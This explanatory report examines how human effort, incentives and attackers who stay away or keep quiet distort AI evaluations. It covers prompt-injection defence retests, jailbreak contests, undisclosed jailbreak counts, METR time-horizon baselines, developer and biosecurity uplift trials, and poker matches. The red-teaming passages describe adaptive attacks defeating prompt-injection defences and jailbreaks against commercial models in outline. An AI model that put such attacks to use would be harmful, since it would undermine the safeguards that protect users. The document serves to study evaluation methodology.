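Someone who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that every defence worked completely, although the model scored just as well without one. Under the adaptive attack, PromptGuard made no difference to this model, while Spotlighting and PIGuard appear to have helped.

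The retest doesn't establish that the original researchers held back, though that is a plausible reason for the documented weakness of their tests. Fixed lists were common practice, so a researcher could have used one in good faith. Nasr and colleagues also had more resources than many academic teams, and they write that their aim was to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Their success rate against MELON also depended on what the attacker knew, rising from 76% to 95% with full details of how the defence worked.

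Nasr and colleagues had their own incentive in the retest, since their paper needed some of the defences to fail. That is less worrying, because they checked their successful attacks by hand. They advise people who propose a defence to attack it themselves, since those people know its weaknesses best, and to make it easy for others to attack. The second recommendation seems more dependable, because it doesn't rely on people working hard to undermine their own results.

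### A contest that nobody's defence survived

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 human attackers collectively defeated every challenge. The top competitor won $8,000. Each challenge also had a $200 prize for the shortest successful attack, and others could take over that prize by finding a shorter one.

The human effort behind that result was very uneven. Nasr and colleagues compared the humans with their automated attack on 29 scenarios. Treated as one team, the humans succeeded on all 29, while the automated attack succeeded on 69%. But only three individuals attempted every scenario. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the automated attack beat the other two. Nasr and colleagues point out that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and that the comparison would be more reliable if everyone made the same number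 of attempts.

Average success rates from the contest are hard to interpret for the same reason. Participants attacked matching versions of a task, one with a defence and one without, and didn't know that there might be a defence. When the defence was a filter called PromptGuard, their success rate was higher than with no defence for five of the six models. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% of submissions to 23.8%. Probably different people attempted the two versions, or people had learned something from one before trying the other, since a filter that blocks some attacks is unlikely to have made the model easier to fool.

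Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions to an open contest may come from inexperienced people, or from people sending the same thing repeatedly, perhaps with a script. Contests can also include people who use their access for something other than red teaming. If nobody had broken a challenge, many such submissions would have looked like a thorough test.

### Attackers who stay away

A participant count excludes people who could have broken the system but chose not to take part. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo of its new safeguards for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the aim was to find a universal jailbreak. A summary of that account gives 339 participants and over 300,000 chats, and HackerOne reports that four successful teams shared $55,000.

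Those successes show that capable people took part, but the number who stayed away is unknown. A skilled attacker might sit out a challenge because they object to the company's terms, to working for a prize they may not win, or to handing over a method that the company will keep. Such absences matter most when a contest ends without a successful attack, because the missing people could include the few specialists capable of one.

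Progress through the challenge's eight levels was also an imperfect sign of success. VentureBeat reported early in the week that a website fault had let some people, including the well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, advance without jailbreaking the model.

Fear of punishment gives people another reason to stay away. Attacking a commercial model normally breaks its terms of service, and the company may close the attacker's account. AI Village recalls that the DEF CON organisers needed access keys that the companies wouldn't ban for repeated requests on forbidden topics. The effect of this risk on the number of people who test AI systems is undocumented.

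In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked AI developers to promise protection from both for safety research in the public interest. This could bring in careful people who now stay away. It would do less about someone who doesn't fear the company and prefers to keep an attack private.

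### Attackers who keep quiet

Researchers can hold working attacks that the public doesn't know about. The security firm 0DIN (2026) wrote that it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 when another one made the news in June 2026. 0DIN calls 11 a minimum because its testing was cut short when Anthropic withdrew the model under a US export-control directive, three days after its release. It had counted 91 jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7.

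The falling numbers suggest that the newer model was harder to break with known methods. They don't measure how serious each jailbreak was, and the firm has an interest in finding many because it offers a scanning tool for this kind of testing. The post shows why the absence of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that none exist, though it doesn't show that 0DIN hid anything from Anthropic.

An announced attack may also be unproven. The jailbreak in the news was Pliny's, and 0DIN names it as the immediate cause of the export-control directive. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed it. When attackers keep part of a method to themselves, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the attacker is claiming too much or the company is dismissing too much.

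People who work for or with a company have other reasons to stay silent. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that employees who red team their own company's products may have conflicting incentives, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly. They also note that companies sometimes compensate outside experts with prestige, free model access or job opportunities.

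A tester who hopes for a job or another contract might plausibly avoid embarrassing the company, though no one has documented this yet. They might equally work harder to impress it, since finding a serious flaw is an obvious way to show skill. Gillespie and colleagues make an argument about labour conditions and didn't measure how such hopes affected testing.

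## How does weak effort by baseline participants distort claims about AI capability?

Suppose researchers give 100 tasks to people who could solve 80 of them. The people are bored and immediately give up on 40 tasks, chosen more or less at random. They solve four fifths of the other 60 and score 48%. A model that scores 60% looks better than human, although the same people would have beaten it by 20 points if they had kept going. The model ranks higher once people give up on more than 25 tasks, because solving 80% of the other 75 gives them 60%.

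Suppose people could solve 80 of 100 tasks but quit 40 of them. If they quit at random, scoring only the 60 tasks they attempted gives the correct figure of 80%. But people are more likely to give up on tasks that look hard. If the 40 abandoned tasks include all 20 that they would have failed, they solve everything they attempt. Ignoring the abandoned tasks then gives 100%, and counting them as failures gives 60%. The researchers can't work out the true figure from the scores, because they don't know which of the abandoned tasks people could have solved.

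### Human time as a yardstick

METR faced this choice when it designed the time horizon, one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software, which take people from a second or two to many hours.

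METR times people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For four attempts, this means multiplying the four times together and taking the fourth root, so that one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average.) The result is the task's length, t. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

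Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the model succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on two thirds of tasks half as long. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

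Because t and h appear only as a ratio, an error that scales all the human times by the same factor scales every model's horizon by that factor too. If every task's length is twice what it should be, so is every model's horizon. t is a nominal time because METR records how long people took, regardless of what they were doing.

### What the pay encouraged

METR used 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. The paper's appendix lists about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the success rate 62%. The participants were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other participants.

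Even skilled people with money at stake may not try hard. Kwa and colleagues write that the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Some people also lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, possibly because they were interrupted or got bored.

METR then calculated a time horizon for the participants, using the same method as for the models. It paid people for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a horizon of around eight hours, but the result was about 1.5 hours. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken the professionals.

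METR calls the human figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, and it warns against comparing the figure directly with a model's horizon. This explanation is plausible, but METR lists the causes of failure without saying how many failures each one produced. Some participants would have failed however long they worked, so the horizon of fully motivated people could be anywhere from slightly above 1.5 hours to eight hours or more.

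### Why the error can run either way

Suppose four people could finish a task in 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, but the two slower ones give up after an hour. Counting those two attempts as failures gives a human success rate of 50%, even though all four people were capable of the task. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will then look more reliable than people.

METR's method discards the failures and keeps the two successes, which took 2 and 4 hours. Their geometric mean is about 2.8 hours, half the proper length. If other tasks lose their slower participants in the same way, a model whose horizon should be 5.7 hours will be measured at 2.8. The same two people quitting therefore makes the model look too weak here, though it makes the model look too good in the other calculation.

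Other kinds of low effort push the horizon in different directions:

| What participants do | What happens to the yardstick | Effect on a model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slower people give up | Only fast times remain, so tasks look shorter | Too low |
| Someone guesses quickly and is right | The task looks shorter | Too low |
| People succeed but take their time | The task looks longer | Too high |
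| People do poor work on a task with a fixed eight-hour limit | The score a model has to match falls | Too high |

The last row covers seven research tasks where METR told people to get the best score they could in eight hours. A model passes if it reaches the average human score. Participants had AI tools, which may have raised their scores and so counteracted the effect of any slacking.

Kwa and colleagues kept only successful attempts because measuring how people's success on each task depends on time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect, and because they wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to models, such as boredom. They acknowledge that this choice probably makes their estimates of task length too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If so, they may be underestimating how fast models are improving.

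In a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, so a five-hour horizon would become 6.4 to 7.4 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Weak effort of this kind therefore seems to have made the models look somewhat less capable than they were, while hardly affecting the estimated speed of progress.

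### Slow because of unfamiliarity

METR also compared contractors with its own staff on real problems from its own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on the four problems both groups attempted. The staff who maintained the code fixed one problem in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes. Staff fixed another in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and produced a solution that still needed changes.

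Familiarity explains much of this difference, so the difference alone doesn't show that the contractors were slacking. Maintainers knew where to look, while contractors had to ask what some of the tools were or remind themselves of a statistical method. One of the simplest problems, which involved writing comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half.

The two groups differed in both background and pay, so comparing them can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of effort. METR could test these separately by giving some contractors a few days to learn the code before timing them, or by offering different pay to two similar groups of contractors. If contractors who had learned the code were still several times slower than maintainers, effort would become a more likely explanation.

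METR's reviewers watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up or recalling things they needed to know. A regular employee wouldn't need to do most of this, so it makes a task look longer even when participants are trying.

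The right comparison depends on what the reader wants to know. The models METR tested succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and that a two-hour task is better understood as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. To estimate when a model could replace an experienced maintainer, a reader would need to use the maintainers' times, which are much shorter.

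### The dispute over METR's baselines

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times are too long, which makes the models' horizons too high. He points out that METR recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful attempts per task. If one of three people takes three times as long as necessary, the task's estimated length rises by 44%.

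Witkin's main complaint about effort is that METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. Participants who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time for the task. The fastest participant got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average. Witkin argues that most people couldn't expect to be fastest and so had good reason to go slowly.

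METR thinks the same scheme encouraged people to hurry. Both could be right, depending on whether the participant had another task to move on to. Someone who earns $80 an hour can make another $80 by stretching a task by an hour, but if another task is waiting, they could earn the same $80 there and also get closer to another success bonus. According to Witkin, the average participant attempted about four tasks, so people may have hurried through the early ones and lingered over the last, but neither side has published evidence that they did.

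His other evidence for inflated times is the gap between contractors and maintainers, along with the time people spent on instructions. This is good evidence that the contractors were slower than experts who know the code, but it provides little information about the effect of hourly pay.

A common defence of METR is that an error shared by all the tasks wouldn't change the trend, which follows from the formula. If every task were really 5 to 18 times shorter than METR believes, models would reach any given horizon 10 to 18 months later than the graph suggests, assuming the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models released since 2023. That delay matters for planning, but it doesn't change the conclusion that progress is fast.

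Witkin replies that the error may vary by task, since specialists might save proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones. If they could do METR's one-hour tasks in 30 minutes and its sixteen-hour tasks in two hours, what METR counts as four doublings would be only two, and horizons would be doubling half as often. The objection is serious in principle, but the bias from dropping failures also grows with task length and works in the opposite direction, and doubling times barely changed in ErnestScribbler's analysis. That analysis couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger participants to the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

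Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between participants would move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a note from METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Comparing models with people who gave up

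*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed 50% success target is arbitrary and may be unfair to models, because people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. It proposes using the human failures, rather than discarding them, to find the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's participants. By this measure, GPT-5's horizon was 4.5 hours, compared with 2.3 hours by METR's, and horizons doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8 months over the same period.

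The idea is reasonable, but it makes the result depend heavily on whether people tried. The model and the people each have a curve for how success declines with task length, and the new horizon is where the curves cross. If a and b are the intercept and slope of each curve on a logarithmic scale, the crossing point is:

log t = (a_model − a_human) / (b_human − b_model)

When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so a tiny change in human performance moves the crossing point enormously. This happened with Claude Opus 4.5, for which *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a crossing point of about 844,000 years. If well-motivated people would have done roughly twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes.

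Nobody took 844,000 years seriously as a measure of ability, and the writer used the result to call for better human baselines. Forecasts of when models would overtake people varied less. METR's human data imply that people succeed on about 22% of sixteen-hour tasks. Using that figure, the original post projected that models would overtake people at every task length in September 2026. Assuming instead that motivated people would succeed 80% of the time moved the date to April 2027. The delay is only seven months because the projection assumes that models would close the remaining gap very quickly.

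### Fewer measured times for longer tasks

METR still contracts people to attempt most of its tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It also still uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking that a task worked.

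Those substitutes have become more important as models have improved. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that should take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the whole collection typically has about four human attempts per task, and that an expert's estimate replaces the measured time for 29% of tasks.

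A bored participant can't distort an expert's estimate of how long a task takes, but the estimate isn't a measurement, and it may be wrong for a ten-hour task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave this as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval for that horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's website now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

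Nguyen and Fithian also found that among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much less of an achievement for a model than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty in this range partly because people spend so much of a short task reading instructions.

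In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. In one of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Low effort by human participants is less of a worry when they outperform models, because trying harder would probably have increased their lead.

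### "Superhuman" scores on benchmarks

METR published enough about its participants for critics to argue over, but most benchmark reports don't. The *HumanVQA* audit found a time limit in only one of 49 reports with a human baseline, and 28 of the 49 didn't say how many people took part. Readers of those 28 reports can't tell how many people produced the human score or how careful they were.

*HumanVQA* calls this a gap in documentation and doesn't claim that the original studies were careless. Of the 47 reports that state a human score, 40 give a figure above 70%. Some benchmark designers wanted only to show that people could do the task, and a few capable volunteers are enough for that.

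The same researchers showed how much the missing details can matter by asking people questions about images under several conditions. People answered 67% correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. They answered 81% correctly when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the hurried condition and only 6 beat them in the relaxed one. So whether seven of the models counted as "superhuman" depended on when people read the question and how long they saw the image, which benchmark reports rarely mention.

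The researchers imposed the short viewing time, so this tested viewing conditions rather than effort. Still, a participant who chooses to rush through the images may lose accuracy for similar reasons. People who take their time can also score badly. On one benchmark with small details in large images, they got 61% right, compared with a published human score of 99%. Participants couldn't zoom in, so trying harder might not have helped.

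Low effort is a greater risk when the human score comes from low-paid crowdworkers. For example, a worker might earn 40 cents per question, whether or not the answer is right. Answering carefully takes three minutes and earns $8 an hour, while skimming takes one minute and earns $24. If careful workers get 90% right and skimmers get 70%, a model that gets 80% is superhuman only compared with the skimmers. A reader who sees only the average human score can't tell which kind of worker produced it.

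*STREAM (ChemBio)* raises the related problem that model reports may describe a score as above the human average without saying how expert the humans were. A model can beat an average crowdworker who tried hard and still be much worse than a specialist. A "superhuman" claim therefore needs a description of both the people and their motivation.

Weak effort does less harm to comparisons between models than to comparisons between models and people. This was true of both METR's trend and the *ChatBench* pilots. People in the pilots did better when working with OpenAI's GPT models than with a smaller Llama model, and *ChatBench* reports that this gap persisted after the researchers began paying for correct answers.

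### Percentiles on contest leaderboards

Contest leaderboards offer a cheap human baseline because hundreds or thousands of people have already competed. A developer can enter a model's score and announce that it beat 90% of human entrants, but in many open contests those entrants include people who submitted one quick attempt and never returned.

Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest and the model beats 900 of them. If 600 entrants were casual and the model beat them all, it beat 300 of the 400 serious entrants, which puts it at the 75th percentile among people who were trying. More generally, if a share c of entrants are casual and the model beats all of them, a percentile of p on the full leaderboard corresponds to (p − c)/(1 − c) among the rest:

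| Share of casual entrants | Share of serious entrants beaten by a model at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

In the last row, every serious entrant beat the model, although it still outranked 90% of the field.

An analyst could try to remove casual entrants by excluding anyone with fewer than, say, five submissions. This helps, but it brings back the problem of keeping only successful attempts. People who do well early are more likely to continue, so the remaining field may be stronger than a group of equally motivated people would have been. The cutoff would also exclude a talented person who needed only two submissions.

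The number of people who beat the model is more informative than the model's percentile. In the example, that number is 100 whether the other 900 people worked for months or for five minutes. Casual entrants can inflate the percentile, but they can't change this count. The count can still be too low if strong competitors held back or stayed away.

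## Do participants try equally hard with and without AI?

Most uplift trials randomly assign which people or tasks get AI, and treat the difference in results as the effect of AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, patience and motivation at the start, but it doesn't keep them similar. In a drug trial, the comparison group can be given a placebo without knowing it, but participants would notice if they were given a fake chatbot for eight weeks. They therefore know whether they have AI, and this can change how hard they work.

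*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that proper random assignment deals with differences in motivation between people who adopt AI and people who don't. This is true of the motivation people bring with them, but not of motivation that the assignment creates, such as the disappointment of someone who signed up to use AI and got a search engine. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), and list participants' expectations among the main difficulties.

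### How unequal effort creates or hides an effect

Suppose that everyone in a trial gets 20 hours and finishes one task per hour of full effort, with or without AI. The people with AI enjoy the work and have an effort fraction of 0.9, so they finish 18 tasks each. The people without it feel unfairly treated and have an effort fraction of 0.6, so they finish 12. The trial shows a 50% gain from AI, even though AI didn't change how much anyone could do in an hour of full effort.

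Now suppose that AI really does raise output to 1.5 tasks per hour of full effort. The people without AI work at 0.9 and finish 18 tasks. The people with AI let the chatbot carry them and work at 0.6, so they also finish 18 (20 × 0.6 × 1.5), and a real gain of 50% has disappeared. In both cases:

measured ratio = true ratio × (e with AI / e without AI)

Whether coasting counts as an error depends on the purpose of the trial. An employer who wants to know what will happen if staff get a chatbot should include the effect of coasting, because staff may coast too. Someone worried about determined attackers needs to know how much AI helps people who are trying their hardest. Discouragement in the comparison group distorts the result for both, because people who lack AI outside a trial usually haven't just been denied it in a random draw.

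### METR's developer experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 software developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

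Every developer worked under both conditions, so nobody was assigned to a group without AI, but developers could still vary their effort from task to task. Because the trial measured time, lower effort would lengthen the recorded times. If AI did not change the effective hours a task required, an effort fraction 16% lower on the AI tasks would produce the whole slowdown.

The evidence that developers tried less hard with AI is mixed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time on AI tasks, and one was on Twitter while waiting for AI output, though waiting took up only about 4% of the time. After the trial, 69% kept using the AI code editor. They may have been happy to work more slowly if the work felt easier, or they may have wrongly believed that the editor saved them time.

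Developers also chose the order of their tasks. Anyone who did the no-AI tasks first, while fresh, would have made AI look slower. METR heard no reports of this but couldn't rule it out.

METR paid developers $150 an hour both with and without AI. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because developers might have split up their tasks or lowered their standards to earn it. The flat rate gave them no financial reason to favour either condition, but it also gave them no financial reason to work quickly.

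Rule-breaking and drop-out were too limited to explain the result. Reviewers found forbidden AI use in 3 of 54 recordings of no-AI tasks, and at least one case was apparently accidental. Developers failed to finish 7 no-AI tasks and 6 AI tasks that they had promised to do. Those with no such lapses showed a slowdown of 21%. Developers also dropped 24 other tasks on purpose, but METR reviewed these and found no connection with whether AI was available.

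### When developers won't work without AI

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. It cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part in a study that would make them do half their work without AI.

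Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

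METR attributes the refusals mostly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but says the lower pay probably contributed. Both changed between the two experiments, so the results can't show how much each mattered.

Holding back a task is different from doing it half-heartedly. For example, a developer might have ten tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. If she withholds the first five, the trial will show no benefit from AI, however hard she works on the tasks she submits.

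Leaving a task unfinished after it has been randomly assigned is worse, because the comparison is then no longer random. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. If people abandon the hardest no-AI tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is.

| What people do | When | Likely effect on AI's measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
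| Keen AI users decline to take part | Before assignment | Too small for developers in general |
| Developers hold back tasks that suit AI | Before assignment | Too small for their work as a whole |
| Developers abandon hard no-AI tasks | After assignment | Too small |
| Developers coast when they have AI | Within a task | Too small |
| Developers work listlessly without AI | Within a task | Too large |

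The last row is one reason METR's estimate might not be too low. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who feels that way may also work slowly on the no-AI tasks they do submit, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so two "completed" tasks may represent different amounts of work.

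### Biosecurity trials

Biosecurity researchers use uplift trials to find out whether AI could help untrained people do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 novices and gave 77 of them AI and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 nominal hours per person. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus "upon completion of the protocol".

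Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but it couldn't rule out a substantial one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

On average, people attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Twelve people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group. In a final survey, 4 of the 76 admitted using one anyway, and 7 gave no answer. Excluding those four didn't change any conclusions.

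The trial also contains some evidence about discouragement. As the weeks passed, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it did. The internet group therefore had a growing reason to feel disadvantaged, but their ratings of their own effort fell only slightly. On a standard workload questionnaire, both groups averaged 5.7 for effort in the first week, and in the last week the averages were 5.4 without AI and 5.1 with it. Differences between individuals were much larger than these differences in averages. A lower rating could mean that someone was trying less hard or that AI had made the work easier.

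*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical attacks. One group worked for a day without AI, another worked for a day with it, and a third worked for a day without it and then used it to revise their plans the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI. Amazon found a material benefit from AI in one of four weapons domains, and reports that the model no longer exceeded its thresholds after further safety work.

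The third group's improvement is hard to interpret because nobody revised a plan for a second day without AI. Some of the gain could come from the extra day's work, but fatigue or boredom could also have masked a gain. Amazon partly guarded against this by also requiring a benefit when comparing people who wrote plans from scratch with AI to people who did so without it. Both of those groups worked for one day, but they still knew whether they had AI.

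### Low stakes in the trial, high stakes outside it

Trial participants earn an hourly wage even if they fail, whereas a real attacker may care enough to work for months, practise with the AI and start again after every failure. This difference matters for much of the field, since seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees aimed in some way to assess worst-case misuse.

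Low effort can hide the effect of AI even when both groups try equally hard. Suppose a project takes 200 hours of full-effort work without AI and 120 with it, and a trial gives participants 156 hours. If everyone works at 70% effort, they each do the equivalent of 109 full-effort hours, and nobody in either group finishes. At full effort, everyone with AI would finish and nobody without it would. The same AI produces either no measured effect or the largest possible one, depending on effort. An attacker with 1,000 hours to spare would finish either way, and AI would only save time.

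A null result with weakly motivated people is therefore good evidence about people like them, but much weaker evidence about determined people. It still has some value. The laboratory novices attended almost every session, and the researchers think so few succeeded because the work was harder than their pilot tests had suggested. People who used AI more heavily weren't significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could test this. This is some evidence against the idea that participants would have succeeded if they had used AI more, although struggling participants may have used it more often.

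A member of the research team, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. The researcher also warns that such trials could underestimate what AI makes possible, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But more effort wouldn't remove every obstacle for an attacker, who would have to find the working laboratory and materials that the trial supplied. The researcher concludes that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

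### Making effort equal, or allowing for it

Proper incentives "may have a dramatic effect on participant performance", according to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, but the same bonus for everyone can motivate the two groups differently. At the success rates Hong and colleagues planned for, a $1,000 bonus for success would have been worth an average of about $400 to someone with AI and $190 to someone without it. An organiser could instead reward the best quarter of each group, so that expected pay is the same in both groups and participants compete only within their own. This removes an obvious grievance but doesn't guarantee equal effort, because an extra hour of work may still improve a person's chances more in one group than in the other.

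METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intense experiments to persuade developers to accept work without AI. It could also assign each developer to do all their tasks either with AI or without it, which would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks. But more developers might then refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

Logged hours help to show whether one group worked less. In the first METR trial, the slowdown was 25% when measured from screen recordings and 24% from self-reported times for the same tasks. That check has become harder because some developers now work on something else while an AI agent runs, so one logged hour may cover two tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a small trial in which five people tried to reproduce published research, acknowledges that participants who know they are using AI may be biased. The researchers published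 detailed session logs, so outsiders can at least inspect how people worked.

Checks for forbidden AI use matter because secret use makes the groups more alike. If AI raises success from 20% to 40% and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group will succeed 25% of the time and the apparent benefit will shrink from 20 percentage points to 15. Excluding these participants afterwards can introduce a new bias, because they may be the people who most wanted to succeed, which would leave the comparison group less motivated than the AI group.

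Comparing only people who worked the same number of hours can give a misleading result, because AI may affect how long people work. For example, suppose that each group has 50 keen people and 50 reluctant ones. Keen people who work the full hours succeed 60% of the time and reluctant people 20%, with or without AI. With AI, everyone stays to the end. Without it, the reluctant people get bored, quit and fail. Among people who worked the full hours, the success rate is then 40% with AI and 60% without it, even though AI raised the success rate of the whole group from 30% to 40%.

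| Comparison | Success with AI | Success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 40% | 30% |
| Only people who worked the full hours | 40% | 60% |

The first comparison correctly shows that giving people AI raises success, in this case by keeping them at work. The second makes AI look harmful because it compares a group of mixed motivation that has AI with a keen group that doesn't. AI has no effect on the success of people who work the full hours, but neither comparison shows this.

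In the laboratory trial, this choice changed whether one result was statistically significant. On one of the individual tasks, 69% of everyone assigned to AI succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among people who met the attendance rule, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). The bias is probably small here, since similar numbers left each group and two of those who left each group had succeeded. Hong and colleagues rightly treat the comparison of everyone assigned as the main one.

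Information collected before participants are assigned to groups is safer to use. Becker and colleagues adjusted for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI, which they collected before anyone knew whether AI would be available. An organiser could similarly give everyone a paid practice session without AI and record how hard they worked before assigning them to groups. This would help identify people who were unlikely to try in either group, but not those who would try less after learning that they wouldn't get the AI.

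## Were the human opponents of AI systems playing to win?

People who play against an AI system will lose if they don't try, but how much they mind losing depends on what else is at stake. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers staged matches between people and game-playing programs under different prize rules. These matches are useful for judging how hard the humans tried because the organisers published what they stood to gain.

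### Prize rules in three poker matches

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of the same name that plays two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The researchers asked 33 professional poker players to each play the program for 3,000 hands within four weeks, and offered prizes to the three finishers with the best scores. Only 11 players finished, one of them too late to qualify for a prize.

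Brown and Sandholm (2017) tested their program Libratus at the same game against four specialists, who played for 20 days in a row. Their later program, Pluribus, plays six-player games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) recruited 13 professionals, each with over $1 million in career winnings, and seated five of them with Pluribus each day for 12 days.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand. In two-player poker, professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

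| | DeepStack | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 33 | 4 | 13 |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Prize money | C$8,750 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
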